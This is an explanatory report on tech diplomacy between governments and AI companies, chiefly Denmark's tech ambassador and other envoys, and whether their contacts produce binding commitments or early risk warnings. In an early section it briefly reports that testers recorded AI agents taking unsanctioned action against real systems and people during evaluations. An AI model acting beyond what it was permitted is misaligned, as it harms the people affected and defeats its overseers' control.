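# Diplomatic channels between governments and AI companies, and what they have produced for AI safety

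## Which channels link governments and AI companies, and what would count as a result?

In tech diplomacy, governments deal with technology companies, and with one another about technology, through envoys, international forums and summits. The term dates from 2017, when Denmark appointed the first tech ambassador, who was in effect accredited to an industry instead of a country. Other governments followed. Companies hired former diplomats and ministers to represent them abroad, and both sides now meet at summits and sign joint texts. For AI safety, this contact has produced a result if it has made companies accept duties they cannot drop at will, or has brought governments warnings they would otherwise have missed.

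Tech diplomacy has no settled definition, and Diplo (2023), a foundation that trains diplomats, found none in scholarship or in practice. Bjola and Kornprobst (2025), in *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, offer a usable minimal definition of it as encounters between states and tech companies, which international organisations, civil society groups and scientists may join. They distinguish it from digital diplomacy, which is foreign ministries' use of social media and other online tools for their ordinary work.

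### Why governments go to the companies

When governments have a complaint about a foreign AI product, they often take it to the company that made it as well as to the company's home country, partly because there are so few AI makers. Industry produced over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), which counts 59 notable models from the United States that year and 35 from China. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes from even fewer developers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 percent.

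Those few companies also hold most of the information about their models. According to Stanford HAI, several leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose the size of their most resource-intensive models, or the data and time used to train them. Outsiders also want to know how the models behave. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

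That tally comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about law. It covers the European Union and nineteen jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, from Brazil and Kenya to Japan and the United Kingdom. Each must govern models made elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". That phrase is a little strong, since a government can fine a company that sells in its market, and the EU places duties directly on developers. But outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, and the binding duties fall mostly on firms that buy, deploy or host AI.

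A company's home government can give it orders, while most other governments have to ask. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

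### Four kinds of channel

The channels through which they ask differ mainly in who speaks for whom.

Tech envoys represent states, but their titles (tech ambassador, cyber ambassador, consul general with a technology brief) and instructions vary. According to Bjola and Kornprobst, envoys from Australia, Finland, Germany, Estonia, Spain and Sweden concentrate on cyber affairs, while those from Austria, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Israel build business and investment links with Silicon Valley. An envoy seeking investment has little reason to risk harming the talks by asking about dangerous capabilities.

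Companies sometimes refuse to engage with envoys. In *Silicon Valley tech diplomacy in the shadow of big tech's relegation power*, Eggeling followed diplomats at work in Silicon Valley in the spring of 2024 and saw companies snub them. Eggeling calls a company's ability to ignore a state's representatives "relegation power". Denmark's office had already encountered companies that did not want diplomatic relations, according to *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, a brief from the Danish research institute DIIS. It can also be unclear whose interests an envoy represents. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, reported that the EU had chosen Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the industrial company Siemens, as its AI envoy weeks after Siemens helped to roll back the EU's AI Act. Critics said the choice gave industry lobbyists influence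 over policy.

Company foreign-policy teams work in the other direction, representing the company to governments and international bodies. Microsoft set the pattern by opening what it calls a "Permanent Representation" to the United Nations and the EU and staffing it with former diplomats. *Diplomatic mimes* (Eggeling) calls this imitation of statecraft mimetic diplomacy. AI developers have since recruited more senior figures. Euronews (2025) reported that George Osborne, a former British finance minister, was joining OpenAI to work on OpenAI for Countries, a programme that by the company's account had already worked with more than 50 countries. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions persist* (Dastin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar is a former California Supreme Court justice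 who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace until July 2026, and the job covers relations with the US government and with the many countries where Anthropic is expanding.

A multistakeholder body is a standing forum where governments and companies take part, often with civil society groups and researchers, each speaking for its own constituency. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *What is Tech Diplomacy?* traces the idea to two United Nations summits on the information society, in 2003 and 2005. An AI example is UNESCO's Business Council for the Ethics of AI, through which companies help the UN agency with policy guidance and training. Unlike a summit, such a forum keeps meeting between crises, but its members join voluntarily and can leave.

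The remaining kind of channel is summits and accords. At a summit, ministers or heads of government meet company executives for a day or two, and they usually produce an accord, a public text of shared principles or pledges that has no legal force. An accord commits only the governments or companies that sign it, and one side can write such a text alone. Companies wrote the Cybersecurity Tech Accord of 2018, which Microsoft promoted, without any state. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, aimed its Hiroshima Process of 2023 at the developers of the most advanced AI systems.

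Of the four, envoys are the easiest to count. The Heinrich Böll Foundation cites the European Parliament's research service, which counted 12 such posts in Europe in 2020, and the Tony Blair Institute, which counted 19 tech diplomats worldwide in 2022. By 2025, Bjola and Kornprobst put the number of countries at over two dozen. Eggeling's *Fieldnotes from the Bay* (2024) counts close to forty foreign parties on the US West Coast alone, a larger figure because it includes consulates that devote only part of their work to the technology sector. Some states instead spread the task across their embassies. Brazil has created more than 70 technology sections in its missions, according to the United Nations' *Rethinking Foreign Policy*.

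The growth has not been steady. The US ambassadorship for cyber and digital policy was vacant from the start of the current Trump administration until August 2026, when the Senate confirmed only the second person ever to hold it (Matishak, 2026, *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*). These numbers also measure effort rather than results, since a country can keep an ambassador in Palo Alto for years and learn nothing that wasn't already in the news.

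### Bridge or substitute

Researchers disagree about how talks between governments and AI companies affect the chances of getting rules. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts and concluded that informal diplomacy, meaning flexible channels that include companies and other non-state actors and aim at trust and dialogue, is a practical bridge to binding regulation. They think such talks can give the parties a common language for risk, and they expect the earliest progress in areas such as incident reporting, where nobody has to share sensitive technical details. Their survey also gives a reason for doubt, since the experts ranked companies lowest of all the actors they assessed, largely because of profit motives and a lack of transparency and accountability.

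Critics think diplomatic contact with companies may not lead to anything further. Oxford Political Review's *The Ghost in the Machine of Modern Diplomacy* (2026) says Denmark's 2017 appointment in retrospect "looks more like capitulation", because it accepted companies as diplomatic actors. Ebner and colleagues also report Alais's worry that decisions are moving out of multilateral institutions and into private deals between governments and the companies that need governing. Khoo (2026), in *Rethinking tech diplomacy for small and medium powers*, does not object to contact itself but points out that treaties and diplomatic conventions do not bind companies, so the tools states usually use to pressure each other have little effect on them.

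Both camps want enforceable rules. The figures on existing law don't show which camp is right, since a shortage of binding provisions could mean either that non-binding promises have displaced legislation or that legislation is still on its way. Case histories would be better evidence, such as a promise that a legislature later wrote into law or a bill that a government shelved because a company had promised to act voluntarily.

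### Three tests

Announcements from these channels tend to sound alike, but three tests help to distinguish a result from a meeting: how binding the commitment is, how good the information is, and what caused the company's behaviour.

Start with force. A commitment is binding if breaking it has a legal consequence that someone is entitled to enforce. Most commitments fall short of that, but they fall short by different distances:

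1. A statement of principle, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly. It is so general that nobody could show that a company had broken it.
2. A specific pledge, which names an act and preferably a date, such as giving a government's testers access to a model before release. Outsiders can recognise a breach if they hear of it. Memoranda of understanding, signed statements of intended cooperation, usually belong here, because the parties word them so as not to create legal duties.
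3. A pledge with public reporting. The company also publishes what it did, so outsiders can hold the record against the promise. A breach costs it reputation and nothing else.
4. A contract. The other party can go to court, but only over what the text says.
5. A law. It covers every company within its scope, including those that never agreed to anything.

Public reporting alone does not legally bind a company, but a contract does, and whether a signed document is binding can depend on its wording. Even a legally binding commitment can be weak. California's SB 53 requires high-revenue AI developers to report on their standards and on incidents, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, according to Dastin. That is a small sum for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The EU's AI Act is stricter on paper, but the policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues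 set out to examine, regards its enforcement against frontier developers as politically fragile.

To meet the information test, a company must pass on non-public information about a danger from an AI system or an incident involving one, early enough for the recipient to act. This rules out briefings that repeat published reports and much of what envoys and companies discuss, such as investment and workforce training. Even a prompt warning is of little use to a government that cannot act on it, and almost every AI evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues mapped lacks the power to act on what it finds. This test is also the hardest to apply from outside, because a private warning that worked may leave no public trace. A lack of published evidence therefore weakens the case for a channel but does not prove that the company shared nothing.

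The channel must also have caused the result. It gets no credit for something a company would have done anyway, even something good. Other explanations are easy to find. The historian Margaret O'Mara, in Monocle's *Diplomacy* issue, thought persuasion and diplomacy were unlikely to make large technology companies change their habits, and said that market conditions, competitors, consumers and "the big stick of government regulation" do. Khoo makes a similar point about the EU, whose data-protection and platform laws changed how technology firms behave worldwide because firms had to comply to reach European customers. Good evidence for a channel would be a change that came after the contact, that the company had not already planned, and that governments without such contact did not get. Few cases will meet all three conditions, so judgments about cause are usually a matter of degree.

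An invented case shows how the tests can give different results for a single conversation. Testers at a California company find that its unreleased model can guide an untrained person through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. Three weeks before the planned release, the company's head of international policy tells a foreign ambassador about the finding and says the company will not release the model until it has fixed the problem.

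The promise to wait is a specific pledge. If the company releases the model anyway, the ambassador can complain but cannot sue. The warning is a stronger result because it is non-public, concerns a serious danger, and comes three weeks before release, which would give the ambassador's government time to alert its health authorities or ask to test the model itself. The same warning would not have counted as a result if it had come the day after release.

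The company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it will not accept, may already have required it to hold back any model with this ability. In that case the ambassador had no part in the delay, although the embassy's press release would probably lead with it. But if the company had planned to tell nobody abroad before release, the conversation did cause the warning, which is the only result the embassy can fairly claim.

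## What has Denmark's tech ambassador obtained from technology companies?

Denmark has had a tech ambassador longer than any other country. The post is fairly easy to judge because the foreign ministry gave the ambassador's office numbered targets for 2021 to 2023, and the office published results against them. The office was reporting on its own work, so it probably included every impressive result it was free to mention.

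### The post since 2017

Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, announced the post early in 2017 under the name "digitisation ambassador". In the ministry's announcement, which Diplomatic Portal reposted, he argued that technology was affecting society so strongly that it "has become a matter of foreign policy". He also pointed to the wealth of American tech firms, telling the newspaper *Politiken* that they had amassed fortunes much larger than those of some countries with which Denmark had ordinary diplomatic relations, according to The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017). The ambassador was to talk to companies, research institutions, cities and other governments to understand where technology was going and to promote Danish interests and values.

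In May the ministry gave the job to Casper Klynge, a career diplomat who had served in Kosovo, Darfur and the Afghan province of Helmand. Klynge held a similar view to the minister's, arguing in SBS's *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley* (2017) that the top Californian firms carried more weight in the world than many countries. But companies, unlike countries, have no foreign ministry whose job includes receiving ambassadors, so they can choose not to respond to one.

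Klynge had trouble even getting access to some companies. The ambassador set up in Palo Alto in the autumn of 2017, and the following July told an interviewer that certain companies had been "very, very difficult to get access to", even though the office had tried not to sound like a regulator. The interview, Mountain View Voice's *Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice*, took place a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Klynge was surprised that executives at other firms still insisted the scandal had nothing to do with them. Klynge's public tone had hardened by then, and the job had become one of "gradually forcing through" a sense of social responsibility at company headquarters.

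Klynge seems to have had no way to force companies to cooperate. The one executive Klynge named as accessible was Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, where Klynge later took a job. Klynge would not name the companies that had kept the office out. The Danish Institute for International Studies recorded the same reluctance among companies, so the problem was not specific to Klynge. Klynge called the project a foreign policy experiment, and David Tarp, an adviser in the office, said its staff had to prove that the concept worked.

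Anne Marie Engtoft, later Engtoft Meldgaard, became Denmark's tech ambassador in 2020 after three years at the World Economic Forum. At 33, Engtoft was the youngest Dane ever to hold an ambassador's post, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* (2020). Jeppe Kofod, then foreign minister, wanted a new strategy to accompany the appointment. It was published in 2021 with three themes, as summarised by Euronews: tech companies should live up to their social responsibility, they should uphold democracy, and technology should support the security of Danish citizens.

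In August 2023 the ambassador moved from Palo Alto to the ministry in Copenhagen. The office wanted to be closer to Brussels and to work more with the Nordic countries, Asia and Africa. Engtoft Meldgaard added that relations with the American companies were now mature enough for the team in California to handle day to day. The office announced the move in *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, which is undated but quotes Lars Løkke Rasmussen as foreign minister, a job he took in December 2022.

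The ambassador left the region eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing looks odd, because the same announcement acknowledges that many of the recent breakthroughs in AI came from there. But the staff in Palo Alto stayed, and if the decisions that bind AI companies in Europe are made in Brussels, an ambassador two hours' flight away may be better placed.

In the spring of 2024, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a second strategy, *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World*. It gives priority to AI and quantum technology until 2026 and is more concerned than the first with European competitiveness. Engtoft Meldgaard told Euronews that the aim was to make Europe a "tech superpower".

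It is less clear who holds the post now. In the spring of 2025 Ditte Bjerregaard was acting ambassador, according to a profile on the OECD's AI policy website. Bjerregaard had been deputy for two years and had worked mainly on Denmark's quantum strategy, according to IDSF's *Speaker Profile*, written for a digital security conference. By July 2026 the office's *Meet the Ambassador* page listed Engtoft Meldgaard as ambassador. Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026) reported on 7 September that Engtoft Meldgaard had left after six years and had started three weeks earlier as commercial director of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish company. The office's *Job Opening*, an advertisement for a new adviser with a deadline a week after that report, refers applicants to the deputy tech ambassador, Marie Dørup Olesen, and does not name an ambassador.

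### Five changes in conduct, three of them named

One of the office's 2021 targets was to obtain concrete changes in conduct from major tech companies in at least five cases that Danish authorities had raised. The office's page on this target, *KPI 3* (key performance indicator 3), lists three.

The tech ambassador's office worked with Google to establish Greenlandic and Faroese as standard languages in the Google Play Store, which helps app developers in Greenland and the Faroe Islands, the two self-governing parts of the Danish kingdom. When a Danish football star collapsed with a heart attack, TikTok's recommendation algorithm spread the footage until the office put Danish stakeholders in immediate contact with the company to limit it. The office also helped speed up Apple's approval of CoronaPas, the Danish government's vaccination-pass app, for the App Store.

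The office presents the target as met but does not name the other two cases. The companies involved may have agreed to changes on condition that nobody publicize them, or these cases may be smaller than the three the office listed.

Of the three companies' actions, the office deserves the most credit for Google's and the least for Apple's. Apple had little reason to reject a national government's health app during a pandemic and would almost certainly have approved it anyway. The office claims only to have sped up the approval, though a few days do matter in a vaccine rollout. TikTok had its own reasons to stop pushing the footage, and the office seems to have contributed a fast route to someone who could act. Google had very little to gain commercially from supporting Greenlandic and Faroese, which each have well under 100,000 speakers, and it's hard to imagine the company adding them soon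 without being asked.

None of the three created a lasting obligation. The office's account contains no sign that TikTok promised to treat the next such video differently, or that Apple agreed to a faster procedure for government apps. They were favours, granted when Danish officials knew exactly what they wanted, the request was easy to grant, and refusing would have looked bad. The office had clearly solved the problem Klynge had in 2018 of reaching the right person at all.

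Denmark's success with an app-store language setting is weak evidence of how companies would respond to requests about AI risk. Postponing a profitable model until outsiders had tested it would cost a developer money, and handing over the results of its own tests for dangerous abilities might expose trade secrets or invite a lawsuit.

No listed result concerns AI risk. The TikTok case comes nearest, because a recommendation algorithm is an AI system in the broad sense and this one was doing harm. But the office asked only for relief from one video, not for information about the system or a change in how it worked. The security targets for the same period, listed in the office's *Security*, come no closer to AI risk. They cover NATO's and the EU's links with the tech industry, talks among like-minded countries, foreign influence on social media, and the protection of children online.

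The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs drew up its list in 2021, when few foreign ministries were thinking about advanced AI models, so it would be unfair to blame the office for missing a target on them that nobody had set. The ministry did not have that excuse in 2024, when it put AI near the top of its new strategy and wrote that both short-term and long-term systemic risks need attention. But the strategy included no counterpart to the old target of five changes in conduct, on AI or on anything else. An outsider checking it in 2026 can find out whether the office held its meetings, but it is much harder to establish whether a company did anything differently.

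### What the office learns, and what it publishes

Samuelsen had also wanted the ambassador to gather information. The office's target was at least ten reports a year on important questions of technology policy, and it produced about 20 diplomatic cables and analyses a year, according to its *KPI 6*. These drew on contacts with industry, civil society and other governments, and generative AI was among the subjects.

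The cables are not public, which is normal for diplomatic reporting. The office describes them as "pivotal" to Danish digital policy but gives no example of a policy that one of them changed. The published figure measures only how much the office writes, so readers cannot tell from it whether any cable contained something a company had not already announced.

The 2026 advertisement for a new adviser gives some indirect evidence of what they contain. The adviser will analyse major developments in technology policy, monitor online platforms, large cloud providers and AI, and explain complex technical and regulatory matters in terms that a foreign ministry can use. A ministry needs this work, and an adviser who meets company staff every week will notice shifts in mood before the newspapers do. The advertisement doesn't mention receiving confidential warnings about dangerous models, but it would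 be unlikely to do so even if that happened, and candidates do need a security clearance.

The office claims more on cyber threats. According to its *KPI 18*, it has discussed cyber deterrence and support for Ukraine with tech and security companies in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen, and has exchanged "general cyber threat intelligence" with them. It also brought companies into government consultations with the Nordic and Baltic states and the United States, and included other Danish authorities in the talks. This is closer to actual sharing of risk information than anything else in the record. However, the word "general" suggests trends and patterns of attack more than details a recipient could act on immediately, such as which flaw in which product is under attack.

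The ministry seems to have wanted more than it was getting. In its 2024 strategy, it set out to work for "better, faster and more timely sharing" of information about cyber threats and disinformation campaigns. It reasoned that private security firms are often the first to detect an incident, and that their view of the data is comparable to that of major intelligence agencies.

The same argument applies to AI. A developer is usually the first to find out that its model can help with a cyberattack or has begun to get around its restrictions, and a small country without a frontier developer of its own depends on being told. Yet the strategy does not list warnings about AI models among its aims. On AI, the ministry planned to pursue Danish priorities in international forums, talk with the leading companies about norms, rules and standards, and hire a specialist who understands the technology.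 Hiring the specialist could be the most useful of these, since an embassy needs staff who understand safety tests to ask good questions about them.

The office's best-known gathering is the Cyber and Tech Retreat, which brings cyber and tech ambassadors to the San Francisco Bay Area to meet companies and academics. Denmark has chaired it every year since 2019 with Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology. In 2022 the two countries made the group a formal network of more than 20 states, according to the office's *KPI 10*. More than 30 countries now attend the retreat, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*.

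Companies will find it more awkward to snub thirty countries at a retreat like this than to snub one small country's embassy. But the office's published accounts of the retreat describe who attended and what subjects they discussed, and include no commitments by companies. One of the network's stated goals is to persuade governments to treat contact with the tech industry as a core part of foreign policy, which it could achieve without any company changing its behaviour.

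### Coalitions and the Copenhagen Pledge

Denmark has had more visible success in bringing people together. Its largest project of this kind, Tech for Democracy, started in 2021 ahead of the first Summit for Democracy, an American initiative, and ended with the second summit in 2023. More than 200 partners from governments, the tech industry and civil society took part. The project produced the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy.

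The figure of 200 counts partners in the initiative, not organisations bound by the pledge. Joining the initiative, which dealt with democracy and human rights online, did not make a company legally accountable to anyone.

The practical work took place in "action coalitions", groups of organisations that each took on one problem. There were ten according to the office's *KPI 2*, and more than ten according to the ministry elsewhere. They worked on gender-based violence online, reliable information around elections, and ways for civil society groups to take part in UN meetings remotely. The office credits them with new tools, analyses and policy proposals. Denmark followed up by setting aside 300 million kroner (about 40 million euros) for 2023 to 2026 for a Digital Democracy Initiative, which helps civil society groups in developing countries and crisis regions. Part of that support concerns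 how these groups use AI, but none of it is directed at companies that develop advanced models.

On the same page, the office writes that it contributed "insights and perspectives" to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's two big laws on online platforms. This could matter more than all the coalitions, because those laws bind companies and carry heavy fines. If conversations in Palo Alto helped Danish officials see through a company's objections, then the embassy did contribute to binding rules, and its work would support the view that tech diplomacy can lead to regulation. But the office gives no example of a provision that its advice affected, and Denmark would have had a say in both laws as a member state even without a tech ambassador.

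The office's boldest claim is that Denmark led the effort to establish the EU's own digital diplomacy and won the support of all 27 member states for its vision. That diplomacy began with conclusions that the member states' foreign ministers adopted in July 2022, which included a decision to open an EU office in San Francisco. The Council of the EU normally adopts such conclusions by consensus, so the support of all 27 is less impressive than it sounds. Denmark's claim to have led is still plausible, because it had run an embassy to the tech industry for nearly five years by then and had more experience than any other member state.

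The ministry also credits Danish initiative with getting NATO to pay more attention to new technology, which it says prepared the way for a quantum centre in Denmark under DIANA, the alliance's accelerator programme. In both cases Denmark persuaded other governments rather than technology companies. The results were further diplomacy and, in NATO's case, a research programme.

On quantum technology, Denmark signed an agreement with the United States in 2022, helped shape principles for cooperation among 13 countries, and set up a dedicated hub inside its foreign ministry. On AI, Denmark promises a specialist and a good deal of dialogue in the same strategy. Other countries have a reason to want Denmark's cooperation on quantum technology because it has strong research and companies in the field, but it has no frontier AI developer, so it has less to offer them on AI.

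### Are the rules Denmark's to negotiate?

Jovan Kurbalija, the former diplomat who directs Diplo, thinks a national ambassador can achieve little on AI, however good their contacts. Kurbalija told Euronews in 2024 that Denmark "cannot negotiate AI rules with the tech companies" because that is the EU's responsibility. Kurbalija's one exception was cybersecurity, which on this reading the Lisbon Treaty leaves to the member states.

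Kurbalija is right about the law, and more so since the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The Act applies directly in Denmark and gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise the developers of general-purpose models. A Danish minister's agreement with OpenAI on what its models may do in Denmark could not relax the Act, and the minister would have difficulty imposing anything stricter. However, the exception is probably wider than cybersecurity, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state and the AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes.

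The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs says dialogue with the industry "must complement" Danish and European legislation, and the ambassador's office says it isn't trying to negotiate rules. The ambassador made the same case to parliament's digitalisation committee on 8 February 2024, in remarks published as *Tech ambassadørens indledende bemærkninger til det tekniske møde med Folketingets Digitaliseringsudvalg* (2024). The ambassador argued that the companies were ten steps ahead and had operated for almost two decades with few restrictions, if any. EU laws were there to correct the enormous imbalance between the companies and states, the ambassador said, but diplomatic dialogue was also needed.

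This works as a reply to Kurbalija because making rules is only one of the things a government might want from an AI company. The division of powers in the EU prevents Denmark from legislating but leaves it most of the weaker options. Without permission from Brussels, Denmark could ask a developer to warn it privately when testers find something dangerous. It could sign a memorandum of understanding on access to models for its own experts. It could also write safety conditions into a contract when a ministry buys an AI service, and a Danish court could then enforce them.

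So the harder question is why the office has so little to show on the steps that remain open to it. The remarks to parliament would have been a natural place to mention a result. The ambassador spoke of the EU's digital diplomacy, NATO, Tech for Democracy, and exchanges with industry on cyber threats and disinformation, which the ambassador said had led to "concrete" workstreams, without identifying them. AI came up as a field for responsible global development and as a focus of the strategy then in preparation. The ambassador described no change in any company's conduct and did not mention even Google, TikTok or Apple. These were only opening remarks, and the ambassador may have said more when the committee asked questions.

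The embassy could also be useful in a way the published record would not capture. The ministry believes Denmark has most influence when it acts through the EU. Staff in Palo Alto might learn what a developer can and cannot do and report it home, strengthening Denmark's position in EU negotiations on AI. The office has not given an example of this for AI, though it did, at least in outline, for the two platform laws.

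By 2026 the ministry was listing AI governance first among the topics its tech diplomats deal with every day. According to the advertisement, the new adviser's AI work covers AI-generated content, data centres, digital sovereignty and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The advertisement names the two European laws on platforms and markets, but does not mention the AI Act, model testing or incident reporting. Dependence is a sensible concern after Anthropic's shutdown that June, but it is about losing access to models, and an adviser could work on it for two years without asking developers for their safety test results.

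## What have other governments' tech envoys obtained?

Denmark had neither a large market nor much power to regulate technology companies when it sent them an ambassador. Other governments have sent envoys with more or less leverage, and the differences give some idea of what makes a company respond. No government has obtained much on AI risk. The clearest result is Anthropic's promise to share its findings on risk with Australia. As far as the released papers show, an industry department, not the country's tech envoy, obtained that promise.

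### The EU office in San Francisco

The EU opened its San Francisco office in September 2022 and staffed it with people who had worked on its laws. Its head, Gerard de Graaf, had been the European Commission director responsible for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, according to EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The key staff come straight from the Commission's digital department, which Eggeling found at none of the EU's 139 other representations. Their listed tasks are to explain EU rules to Americans, report to Brussels on technology and policy trends, and collect local views for EU policymaking, and do not include negotiating with companies.

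De Graaf spent much of the first year with top executives, policy teams and technologists, according to a news feature republished by Newsio (2023). By spring 2024, Eggeling found, the staff were travelling to Sacramento, the state capital, rather than to company headquarters. They prioritised contact with legislators such as Scott Wiener and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan because California's digital regulation bills can affect the whole country.

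Wiener later wrote SB 53, California's reporting law for large AI developers. If the EU office contributed to it, that would be the best result on AI risk that any envoy has had. The German Marshall Fund, an American foundation that works on transatlantic relations, brought six members of the European Parliament to Sacramento in March 2024. It reported that the EU was working with California on AI legislation and that the office had been "instrumental", arranging meetings with assembly members and building relationships with state senators. *Welcome to the EU-California Anti-Tech Alliance* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, attacked the connection.

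This is good evidence that the two sides were in contact, but weak evidence that Europe influenced California's legislation. The German Marshall Fund does not name a clause that came from Europe, and Wiener had introduced his first AI safety bill, which the governor later vetoed, before the parliamentarians arrived. California also had many reasons of its own to regulate companies based there. The foundation noted that California, though it agrees with the EU more often than Washington does, has less power than the federal government.

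The office's public record for 2026 includes talks on digital markets and cybersecurity, a visit by the president of the European Parliament and a Europe Day reception, but no commitment from an AI company. A session in November 2024 dealt with international AI governance and safety, according to EEAS's *More from the EU Office in San Francisco* (2024). Companies are unlikely to promise anything at public events, so the public record doesn't rule out commitments made in private.

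When the EU wanted something specific from an AI company, it turned to officials from Brussels. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model, which it had made available only to a few large companies, was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco at the end of May to learn more and ask for access. A longer version of the story in the Miami Herald added that access would probably need the US government's approval. So the EU learned of the danger from a public announcement and asked for details afterwards. About two weeks later an order from Washington led Anthropic to suspend two of its most powerful models, and the Commission was assessing the effect on European users, according to Xinhua's *EU official says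 Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

The EU's other envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, has a brief that does not focus on risk. In September 2026 he told commissioners to concentrate on using AI to raise productivity instead of chasing American and Chinese models, according to *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### France's ambassador for digital affairs

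France's envoy is based at the foreign ministry in Paris and negotiates mainly with other governments. *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), a history of the post by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, traces it to an adviser on internet negotiations in 2005. The post became an ambassadorship "for digital affairs" in 2017. The office had the equivalent of seven full-time staff in June 2025, including an apprentice and an intern, while Denmark had twelve people in Copenhagen alone.

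The think tank says the best-known achievement of the first ambassador, David Martinon, was the Paris Call of 2018, a text on security in cyberspace that both states and companies could sign. His successor, Henri Verdier, had a broader mandate that included promoting French technology companies, and he led a working group on global AI governance before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. France also organised a network of European digital ambassadors, which meets formally twice a year and informally every two months. A core of six or seven member states coordinates every week.

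The post has since changed hands quickly. A decree of 10 December 2025, cited by France's ethics authority, HATVP (2026), appointed Clara Chappaz, who had until recently been the minister for AI. Chappaz had dealt with regulation, funding and legislation as a minister. The ambassador's job was to represent France in the G7, the G20, the UN and the OECD, according to Paris Blockchain Week's speaker biography, *Clara Chappaz*. On 24 August 2026 the government named Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum as the next ambassador, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026). By September Chappaz was joining President Macron's staff as an adviser on investment, digital affairs and AI, as FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026) reported.

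France has had three ambassadors in about a year, and there seems to be no public record of any of them obtaining a safety commitment or a non-public warning from an AI developer. Part of the reason is that their job is to persuade states. A company deciding whether to confide in an envoy will also want to know how long that person will stay in the post.

### Australia, where the envoy was not in the room

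Australia has had an ambassador for cyber affairs since 2017, and later added critical technology to the title. The emphasis has stayed on security. In *Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area*, a 2023 survey for Diplo, Ittelson and Rauchbauer counted "cyber" 479 times in Australia's national strategy and "tech" only 40 times. Denmark's strategy, less than a sixth as long, uses "tech" 77 times.

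Australia's memorandum of understanding with Anthropic contains, on paper, what a tech envoy is meant to obtain. Australia's industry minister was due to sign it with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, on 1 April 2026. Anthropic undertook to share its findings on emerging model capabilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute and to take part in joint evaluations, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026).

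The preparations are unusually well documented, because the government released papers after freedom of information requests. They include a briefing for ministers, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), and emails in which an acting deputy secretary of that department arranged the talks directly with Anthropic's head of global affairs. The briefing lists the prime minister's, finance and home affairs departments as consulted, but not foreign affairs. Emails released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) show earlier drafts going to several more departments, with no foreign ministry official among the visible names. Officials blacked out some names before release, so the ambassador may have seen a draft, but nothing suggests that the ambassador led the work.

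Australian ministers established the contact with Anthropic. An assistant minister met the company in the United States in August 2025 and Amodei at the AI summit in India the following February, partly to move the memorandum along. The first aim listed in the briefing was to encourage Anthropic to invest in Australia, and the background notes discuss data centres and renewable energy in detail. Australia's bargaining position rested on land, power and customers. It had no law that could compel Anthropic to grant such access.

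It is less certain how much Australia gained from this. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes such arrangements as high-level and "non-legally-binding". Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told AAP that safe Anthropic models would not be enough unless models from Google, OpenAI and everyone else were safe too. Anthropic already had similar arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, so Australia probably accepted a standard offer rather than winning a concession. At the end of May, almost two months after the signing, Australia was still setting up the institute that was to receive the findings.

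### Switzerland and Brazil

Switzerland works in San Francisco partly through Swissnex, a public network that connects Swiss research and innovation with foreign technology centres. A survey by Ittelson and Rauchbauer quotes Patricia Gruver, co-founder of a network of tech diplomats, who distinguishes two kinds of work. In the older kind, attachés promote cooperation between companies and universities. In the other, governments engage companies directly to safeguard democratic values and safety. Swissnex mostly does the older kind. One of its tangible products is the survey, which it helped to prepare and which draws on interviews with 37 tech diplomats and company staff who deal with them.

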